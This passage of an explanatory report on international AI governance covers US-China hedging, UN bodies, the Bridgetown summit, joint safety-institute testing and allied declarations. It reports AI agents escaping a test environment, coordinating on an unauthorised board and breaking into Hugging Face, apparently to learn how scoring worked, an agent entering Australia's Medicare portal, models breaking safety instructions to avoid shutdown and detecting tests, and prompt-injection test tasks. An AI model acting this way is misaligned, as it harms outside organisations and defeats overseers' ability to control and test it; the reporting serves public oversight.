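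Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told The Korea Times that "everyone is hedging", but she called her country's position "very precarious". If the State Department applied its warning strictly, Kazakhstan would have to choose. Trump's threat to stop American companies from building data centres abroad might also affect the Nvidia project, whatever Kazakhstan does about China.

Other countries hedge by buying AI technology from both sides. The Saudi company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model, and Saudi Arabia also has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. Japan is much closer to the United States, but Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects it to accept cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". Singapore is considering whether to join the Chinese organisation.

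Hedging gets these countries investment and a choice of suppliers, but it does much less for their safety. A data centre deal does not entitle Kazakhstan to test a model before release or to be told when an AI agent has entered one of its ministries. It could ask for these terms because it has something both sides want, but a government that asks for too much may lose the deal to a neighbour.

### Would a deal between the two help everyone else?

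Whether a deal between the United States and China would help other countries depends on what it covers. If both powers kept people in charge of decisions to attack, or required their companies to test models before release, other countries would be safer without joining the deal. Such a deal would reach nearly all frontier developers. It would also weaken what has been the main domestic objection to regulation in the United States, that American caution lets China take the lead.

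The September channel connects only the United States and China, and neither has promised to pass warnings on to other countries. If a Chinese model broke into an Australian hospital's computers, China might tell the United States but not Australia.

Other countries could also lose their say over the rules. The United States and China, home to most of the world's leading developers, might agree on tests that suit those companies, and everyone else would have to accept the results or do without the models. Trump described the guardrails as something for "the two of us". Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, already see countries such as Britain and Germany as dependent on "the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing" for advanced AI.

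A scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, writing in Global Times, takes the opposite view. He argues that talks between the United States and China reduce miscalculation and give other countries a stable setting to develop regional rules, which the UN could then help connect. He may be right about stability, but he also warns regional groups against rules strict enough to become market barriers, as one would expect from a scholar in a country that wants to export its models.

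The United States and China have so far agreed on too little to exclude other governments. The incident channel is the part other governments could most easily improve, by asking both powers to forward them any alert that concerns their countries. This would require very little of Washington and Beijing, and neither would have to accept an inspector or a global regulator.

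## What can the United Nations do about AI safety?

The United Nations includes the countries left out of the incident channel between Washington and Beijing. Each of its 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, which created two bodies on AI in August 2025: a panel of scientists and an annual conference. Neither body can make rules. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, has since asked governments to go further, most recently at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026.

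An advisory group that Guterres had set up proposed both bodies. A United Nations press release lists other proposals from the group, including a global fund, a network to build expertise, an exchange for technical standards and a small UN office for AI. In September 2024 governments agreed to the panel and the conference as part of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology. They took another eleven months to settle the details.

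### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It publishes an annual report, as well as shorter briefs on single subjects when its members see a need. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that founded the Panel, requires the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may tell governments that current safety tests are unreliable, but may not tell them to ban models that fail those tests.

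The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. He had to balance regions and genders, could pick no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation, and could not pick UN staff. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. The United States, China and Germany each have two nationals on the Panel, while Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis have one each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

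The Assembly created the Panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States requested one on the appointment of the members and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, regretted that a vote had been held, according to the United Nations' record of the meeting.

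The US delegation called the Panel a "significant overreach" and argued that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The Panel is not allowed to recommend policies, so the complaint makes more sense as an objection to what might come later, because Guterres clearly wants the Panel's evidence to lead to common rules.

### What the Panel has published

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The first full report is due in 2027.

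The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers topics from farming to child safety. The Panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems and "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, models have broken their safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so a good test result is weaker evidence that a model will behave well after release.

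Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The Panel also estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries.

The Panel acknowledged that it could not say how much AI has raised the danger of an engineered pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but found little evidence on which ones work. Governments therefore have to act on limited evidence or wait until it may be too late. The Panel is not allowed to draw policy conclusions, but at the launch Guterres told governments, "Do not wait," according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

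The United Nations (2026) called this the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI, but the International AI Safety Report had covered much of the same ground since January 2025 under the same chair. The Panel mainly adds official standing. The General Assembly appointed its members, many of them from countries that were not at the Bletchley Park summit. Governments do not approve its text, whereas they approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line.

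The Panel's members come close to making a recommendation in one passage, where they describe a UN platform for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option". American critics will probably quote that passage, since a UN office coordinates the Panel's secretariat.

### No military AI and no new money

The Assembly limited both bodies to civilian AI. The Panel takes this to exclude autonomous weapons and any military aspect of chemical and biological misuse. The restriction probably made the resolution easier for military powers to accept, but it is hard to apply to frontier models, because a model that can find software flaws can help both a bank's security team and an army's hackers. The bodies also cannot address the most striking subject of the Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi, human control over military decisions. Governments discuss autonomous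 weapons in separate talks in Geneva, which they recently extended to 2028.

The resolution gave the Panel and the conference no budget of their own. UN staff support them "within existing resources", which are shrinking, and donors cover part of the rest. The preliminary report includes thanks to Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

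The conference is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. It is open to governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its agenda includes safe systems, human oversight, human rights, open-source models and help for poorer countries. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They write a summary afterwards, which governments do not have to agree on.

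The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Panel presented its findings, and Guterres made non-binding requests of his own, recorded in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He asked for common minimum standards for frontier systems and common methods of testing them. He also called for a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can reach, block sexual images of children and connect a child in distress to a human.

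Attendance was arguably the main result. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. He must have been defining "discussion" narrowly, because the UN has only about 80 other members, and 90 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration by the end of May. But many governments were certainly new to the subject.

The next Dialogue, in New York in 2027, will be harder because its co-chairs must consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether to keep the Panel and the Dialogue.

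### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, before the New York meeting, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, partly online. The UN expected about 150 participants according to Global Issues, or more than 250 according to Berliner Zeitung. Those expected included ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives, heads of safety institutes and members of the Scientific Panel. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts. The panel held its second meeting alongside the summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

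The hosts had ruled out a negotiated outcome. This avoided a fight over wording in which the least willing government limits what the text can say, but it also meant no government had to commit to anything.

Mottley was the most concrete speaker. According to allAfrica (2026), which carried the UN's news report, she agreed, when asked, that a frontier developer should pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government needs a "kill switch" to shut off a model in an emergency. She argued that a buyer must be able to say "that's it. No more" as a condition of the sale. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, conceded by video that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but he also wanted it to spread faster, especially in poorer countries.

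A kill switch would protect Barbados from a system it had bought, but not from an agent like the one in the Medicare portal, which Australia had not bought and did not know was there. The liability rule would cover that case, but only if somebody told Barbados who had broken in.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also wanted stronger institutions to respond to AI risks, and regional pools of AI chips to give each country a basic level of computing power. They urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which sounds like the appeal by Norway and Finland.

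The Call is a statement by the hosts and has no list of signatories like those of the AI summits. Berliner Zeitung reported that it was unclear who would formally back it and found no evidence of pledges from the US or Chinese governments. For now, its known backers are Guterres, Mottley and any participants who say they support it.

### A framework that is "not a treaty"

Guterres's most ambitious request in Bridgetown was for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, though accounts of what he asked for differ slightly. According to the UN's report, he called on governments to "begin discussions". In the AFP quotation carried by Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, he asked them to develop the framework within the next year, with independent and credible oversight. Governments could easily begin discussions without coming close to developing such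 a framework.

Guterres has listed the framework's parts but has not explained how they would fit together. Mottley's bank offers a way to picture it.

1. Governments agree on terms and test methods, so that a result from one country means something in another.
2. Before a developer releases a model, an independent evaluator tests it by those methods. The developer publishes basic information about the model and its safeguards.
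3. Barbados checks how the model behaves in local conditions, for example in the dialect that the bank's customers use.
4. If an agent built on the model breaks into the bank, the developer or its government reports this across borders. Guterres also wants openness about near misses, from which other countries could learn before anyone gets hurt.
5. Countries that cannot do their part receive money and training.

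Gill's insistence that this is not a treaty suggests that countries would keep their own rules. WAM (2026) reports that Guterres's opening speech called for comparable assessments and common terminology without a single model for every country.

A treaty would take governments years to negotiate and ratify, and the current US administration would almost certainly refuse to join. A voluntary framework can start with whoever is willing, and parliaments can give parts of it legal force later. For example, Australia could use the framework's definition of a serious incident in its legislation on AI incidents, which is due in 2027.

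This choice weakens the independent evaluation. Steps 1, 3 and 5 need only willing governments and some money. Step 2 needs access to an unreleased model, and step 4 needs a developer that notices what its agent has done and admits it. Only the company, or a government with power over it, can provide that access or admission. Guterres has not named the overseer, and a non-regulatory framework cannot compel OpenAI or DeepSeek to grant access. The G7's Hiroshima reports show that companies can ignore a voluntary common format.

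Another objection is that a new instrument could add to the confusion, since the Panel found that more than 40 types already exist and few of them measure their effects. The best answer is that common terms would make the existing instruments comparable, but only if governments and companies rewrite those instruments to match.

### Three billion dollars and 27 centres

Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. According to Berliner Zeitung, the fund aims to raise about $3 billion in initial pledges, and the hosts' statement names no donors. The advisory group suggested such a fund in its final report about two years ago, and there has been no visible funding since.

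Three billion dollars is nearly as much as the UN's regular budget for 2026, but only about 0.6% of what private investors put into AI infrastructure in a single year, which was almost half a trillion dollars by Guterres's figure. The fund could plausibly pay for training, local data and shared computing power, but it could not give poorer countries frontier models of their own.

A network of training and research centres is further along, because it requires less from governments. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres by July 2026. By the Bridgetown summit, there were 27 centres in five regions.

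Much of this is development policy, and some of it could increase risk. A country that adopts AI faster than it trains incident responders has more systems open to attack and too few people to handle incidents. But safety testing also needs people and computers, and poorer countries can do local testing better than a laboratory in California can. The Panel's preliminary report cites a study of machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia. One system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A nurse who speaks Tigrinya could catch that error without access to the model's weights or its developer's permission.

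The Panel's first thematic brief, published the day before the summit, recommends this kind of testing in local languages. Such testing would not have caught the agent in the Medicare portal, but it addresses a danger that people in most countries are more likely to face.

### Should governments use the UN for this?

The best argument for the UN is that every country can take part without an invitation. Unlike the AI summits, the Panel and the Dialogue also have a fixed schedule, and countries that use AI but don't build it can raise their concerns there every year. US allies voted against the United States on the Panel's membership, which suggests that demand for a UN role goes well beyond countries friendly to China. Guterres argues that only the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there. But he admitted in the same conversation that the institutions founded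 after 1945, including the UN, are not equipped for a shift of power from states to companies.

The UN is slow. The Panel's preliminary report came 21 months after the Global Digital Compact. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would have become eight to almost forty times as long over those 21 months. Most of the delay came from governments setting up the Panel, since the scientists wrote their report in about three months.

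A more serious weakness is that the UN relies on what others publish to learn about frontier models. OpenAI's agent was inside the Medicare portal 17 days before delegates met in Geneva on 6 July, but none of them could raise it because OpenAI's security team had not yet logged the incident. The UN's broad membership does not make up for this lack of information. Inspecting models would require an agency with powers that governments have not offered to any UN body on AI.

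The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, so it could not stop the Panel, but the Assembly's resolutions do not bind American companies. It may also see a strategic reason to keep AI out of a forum where every country has one vote and China lends to dozens of them. China's support is easier to get but has required little of it so far, because endorsing the UN as the main channel does not commit it to let anyone examine unreleased Chinese models.

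So the UN is better suited to work that needs many countries but no coercion, such as common definitions, local testing and help after an incident. If the United States and China agreed, it could also pass the alerts they exchange on to the countries concerned. That would require little more than a contact point in each capital, staffed around the clock.

### A new Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. According to Mediafax, he has said he will recommend that his successor pay special attention to controlling AI. How much of his programme survives depends on how much of it the General Assembly decided on and how much he started on his own initiative.

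| Initiative | Rests on | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Assembly resolution | Full report in 2027; members' terms end in February 2029 |
| Global Dialogue | Assembly resolution | New York, 2027 |
| Network of centres | Guterres's invitation to governments | No fixed date |
| Risk Management Framework | Guterres's proposal | Governments to develop it by late 2027 |
| Capacity-building fund | Guterres's proposal | Finding donors |

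The new Secretary-General could let the framework and the fund lapse by not mentioning them. The United States and China can each veto a candidate in the Security Council, so whoever is chosen will have needed the consent of both. That person may therefore be less willing to quarrel with Washington over AI. But an official whom the Trump administration accepted might also be able to persuade it to tolerate common definitions and incident alerts, which would be a much smaller concession than independent oversight of American models.

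## How do national safety institutes work together?

In July 2026 Guterres asked governments to agree on common methods of testing frontier models. Nine countries and the European Union had been working on such methods since November 2024, through a network of their safety institutes. The network has no legal powers, and China is not a member. But the institutes have tested the same models and published what went wrong, so their reports are good evidence of how hard common testing would be.

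### How an institute gets access to a model

Staff at a safety institute give a model tasks and attack its safeguards to learn what it can do and how easily someone could misuse it. They can query a released model as any customer can. If it is open-weight, they can also download it and examine its inner workings. To test a closed model before release, they need the developer's consent or a law that requires the developer to give them access.

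The US government relies on developers' consent to test their AI models. Its main testing body, the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements in May 2026 that let it test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these versions matters because a model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may still be able to, and someone may later find a way round the refusal.

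Like CAISI in the US, Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to compel developers, but it has a public record of finding vulnerabilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some too, since companies choose what to list. Unlike both institutes, the EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers. An institute with neither legal powers nor an agreement with a developer can test only what the public can use.

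### The network and its change of name

The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the institutes as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the launch came with more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content.

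The institutes and their network then began dropping the word "safety" from their names. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. That December, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The US centre has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* noted in October 2026. Singapore and Canada have kept "safety" in their institutes' names.

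The network changed its stated purpose along with its name. In 2024 its members wanted to understand AI's risks and "minimize harm". The UK government's announcement of the new name, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, mentions neither risk nor harm, and presents testing as a way to build public trust and so speed up adoption. But no member left, and according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the US centre still studies whether models could help someone make biological weapons. The new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, since it had already dropped "safety" from the name of its own centre.

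### One model, three scores

The institutes have published three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, general questions | 14, for the general questions |
| Second, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests of five kinds | 10 |
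| Third, July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and leaks), UK (cyber) | Four unnamed models, two for each strand | Agents that face fraud, leaks of private data or hacking puzzles | 9, for fraud and leaks |

The pilot is the clearest example of why testing methods matter. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight Meta model on the same school maths problems. All three showed the model eight solved examples first and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore scored it at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%.

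The institutes then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the limit on how much text the model could write and to how the scoring program picked the final answer out of that text. If the limit cuts the model off before it finishes its working, there is no answer to mark. If the model writes "she has 42 apples left" and the program looks only for a number on its own line, it can mark the answer wrong even though 42 is correct. After the institutes aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

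Debugging could not settle the second disagreement. The reading test includes some questions that the passage doesn't answer, to check whether the model invents an answer. The score, given here out of 100, is 2PR/(P + R), where P is *precision* (how much of the model's answer is right) and R is *recall* (how much of the right answer it gave).

| Institute | Solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
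|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned to this test | 82.7 |

Nobody had made a mistake. The American team had spent more time getting the best out of the model, which testers call *elicitation*.

Suppose governments had agreed to require extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on a test of some dangerous ability, and a model got scores like these. It would need the safeguards if the Americans tested it, but not if the British or Singaporeans did. A developer that could choose its tester would avoid the Americans, and a government could choose whichever set-up put its own companies' models below the threshold or a rival's above it. The higher score is usually the better guide to a dangerous ability, because a determined attacker will also look for the most effective prompt.

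An agreement that sets a capability threshold would have to specify the model version, the prompts, the text limit and the scoring. It would also have to define how hard testers should try, which is difficult because nobody can rule out that a better prompt exists.

The network addressed these points in its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), completed for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a test, keep settings and scoring comparable, improve elicitation, and log and debug the results. It is voluntary and intended for outside evaluators. The members plan to address AI agents next.

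### When the marker is also a machine

In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. They tested in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, which covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. Singapore ran the tests in every language on Moonshot, its own testing software. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

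Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report names both models but doesn't say which got which score. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, though on privacy they did worse in English than in several other languages.

People cannot read every answer in a large test, so testers often have another AI model mark the answers. The institutes used both human and AI markers and compared the results. Their marks differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In one case, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and suggested legal advice. The AI marker passed this answer because it contained a warning, while the human reviewer failed it because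 it still helped the user run the test. This was the most common kind of disagreement. If an AI marker is less reliable in Japanese than in English, a gap between a model's scores in the two languages may come from the marker rather than the model.

Reviewers also work under different laws. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there.

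### Testing agents

The third exercise tested the systems most like the one that entered the Medicare portal. In the fraud and leaks strand, the institutes gave two agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were no longer included. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger.

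*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. These are much lower than the scores from conversation tests a few months earlier, but the models and tasks were different, and an agent could also fail an innocent task through incompetence. When tested in English, the agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the innocent tasks.

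Incompetence can also make an agent look safe. On leaks of private data, the weaker agent passed 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English, so a regulator who saw only the pass rate would have concluded that it was safer in Farsi. Canada's institute concluded that the agent was just worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi and at using the translated tools. The institute expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they improve.

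AI judges were also less reliable on these tasks than on conversations. One of the two judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%, depending on the language. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

In the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office had two open models attempt 119 hacking puzzles under different settings. Some failures were the testers' fault. One puzzle named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Such faults could make a model look less dangerous than it is, though a more capable model might have got round them. The report is also inconsistent about the effect of *temperature*, a setting for how random the output is. In its main analysis, Model E gets worse as temperature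 rises and Model F hardly changes, but its closing advice reverses the two.

The institutes wanted to find out how to test agents, so they did not present the results as a verdict on particular models. The exercise was useful for that purpose, because most of these problems would have stayed hidden if one institute had published a single score.

### Who runs the tests

Membership does not mean that an institute can test a model by itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published record of all three exercises to code what each of the ten members did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Australia ran tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the third. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises.

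Kenya's role grew over the exercises. In the second, its staff reviewed and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the third, they also wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, but Singapore ran the tasks and the scoring followed Singapore's framework. Adan and colleagues point out that the automated judges did worst in languages such as Kiswahili, whose speakers were best placed to notice the errors but had the least control over the scoring.

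Lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, because Canada is rich and its role was similar to Kenya's. The documents do not show whether either country wanted to run models. Dividing the work also makes sense, since ten institutes do not each need to repeat the same test. But an institute that has only translated and marked would struggle to check a result it doubted.

### $15 million and $90 million

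The British institute has a budget of nearly $90 million a year, compared with about $15 million for the US centre, according to Lee and Hedlin's November 2026 commentary in Delo. Transformer had reported about the same ratio in July, and added that the British institute has more than three times the staff. These figures are approximate because they come from journalism and commentary rather than published government accounts.

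Transformer reports that Congress appropriated $10 million of the American institute's $15 million budget, and that the other $5 million is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. A House bill would raise the budget to $20 million. Lee and Hedlin compare the budgets with Stanford's count of notable AI models released in 2025, which was 59 for American developers and one for British developers. The United States therefore has far more models to test than Britain but spends about a sixth as much on testing.

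The US centre's main problem is its lack of authority, which more money would not solve. Transformer describes its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but in 2026 the White House repeatedly overrode or bypassed the centre. In April officials removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website on the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. In October, CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

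### Does technical cooperation survive political quarrels?

People who work on AI policy often hope that engineers can keep cooperating while their governments argue, and the network's membership supports that hope. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement and ordered its agencies out of 66 international bodies, but the British institute still listed it as a member of the network in July 2026. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the centre, also published the network's points of agreement on testing in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

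The US institute helped to lead the pilot joint test, but the full reports on the next two exercises do not list it as a participant. Adan and colleagues count it in the second exercise but not the third. The cyber strand, however, used test software written by the US centre. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025, so for more than a year the network has produced guidance but no new joint results.

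The cooperation that has survived requires governments to share less. They can agree on how to write a good test without revealing anything about an American company's unreleased model. Two countries have also cooperated more closely. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported in November 2024 that the American and British institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model. The two institutes still have a memorandum on sharing research and testing, but there is little public evidence of how much they exchange.

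The network's record also can't show whether technical work would continue through a dispute between rivals, because all its members are US allies or partners. If Washington and Beijing exchange testing practices, as Bessent proposed, they could use the network's published methods, but they would still have to agree on whose test set-up to accept.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

Safety tests make a difference only if somebody acts on the results. In the United States, Transformer notes, neither the companies nor the rest of the government is legally required to listen to the centre. Its staff appear to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government used export controls to force the model offline in June 2026, but political advisers influenced that decision far more than the test results did. The British institute cannot block a release either, but it has the advantage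 of influence within government because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

Other governments often cannot see the results. The third joint report does not name the models tested, and the US centre has stopped publishing its assessments. Some secrecy is justified. In a post for the network, Canada's institute recommended that evaluators disclose their purpose and methods but withhold details such as chemical and biological test questions, which could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. The governments and companies behind November's Paris Call plan to put non-sensitive results in a public repository, according to ABC Color.

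These limits affect the Australian committee's idea that companies training models abroad could meet its proposed testing requirement through the network. The American or British institute would have to share its findings on an unreleased model with the Australian government, and the developer would probably have to agree. So far, the network has published shared methods and joint tests, but no procedure for sharing such findings. Australia's institute has run models in two of the three exercises, so it could do some of the testing itself if a developer gave it access.

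## What have allied governments agreed since September 2026?

Only governments can make developers act on the dangerous abilities that safety institutes find in their models. Since September 2026, two groups of governments, most of them US allies or partners, have signed declarations calling for firmer control of frontier AI. These are examples of *allied coordination*, meaning joint action by like-minded states, with or without the United States. The United States has so far signed neither declaration, and neither creates a legal duty.

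### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face was the first of the summer's incidents to become public. OpenAI had given a large group of agents a hacking test. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

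METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked outside organisations during tests, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance of this above 10%. Within days Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for slower development of frontier AI, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

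The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that these warnings from inside the industry prompted his initiative (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The break-ins are firmer evidence than the warnings. Hubinger's 10% is one person's judgement, and Norwegian AI researchers disagreed about the risks and the pace of development. The companies also have a commercial interest in which rules governments choose. In a Chatham House comment, *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), Krasodomski advised governments to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to let it become a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

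### The Call for Control

Støre recruited his first partners by text message. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, replied within ten minutes that Canada would join, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. At about the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Emmanuel Macron on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, the French islands off Newfoundland.

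On 21 September Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at UN headquarters in New York. The text is on the website of the Finnish president, as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", and let qualified independent evaluators see enough to judge the risks.
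- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, and enable *verification*, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement.

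The signatories addressed their demand for "mandatory" testing, the word that led news reports, to companies. No government undertook in the Call to pass a law requiring tests, and only a legislature or regulator can make them mandatory in the usual sense. A company that adopts a rule to test every model can later drop it, as several did with their pledges to pause. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the signatories did not specify any thresholds or create an agency.

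The Call brought back capability thresholds, which the last two AI summits had dropped. The signatories want an institution that responds when a model crosses one, which depends on someone finishing the work begun in Seoul to define those thresholds.

The first signatories were leaders or foreign ministers from 20 states, plus the president of the European Commission. Some reports say 21 states, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The states included Australia, Canada, Germany, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Half were small states, including Estonia, Iceland, Moldova and Singapore. Kazakhstan, which had already joined both the American and the Chinese AI groupings, also signed.

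The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently been "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". One of those systems was Australia's Medicare. Anthony Albanese signed for Australia two days after his office heard about the breach and three days before the public did.

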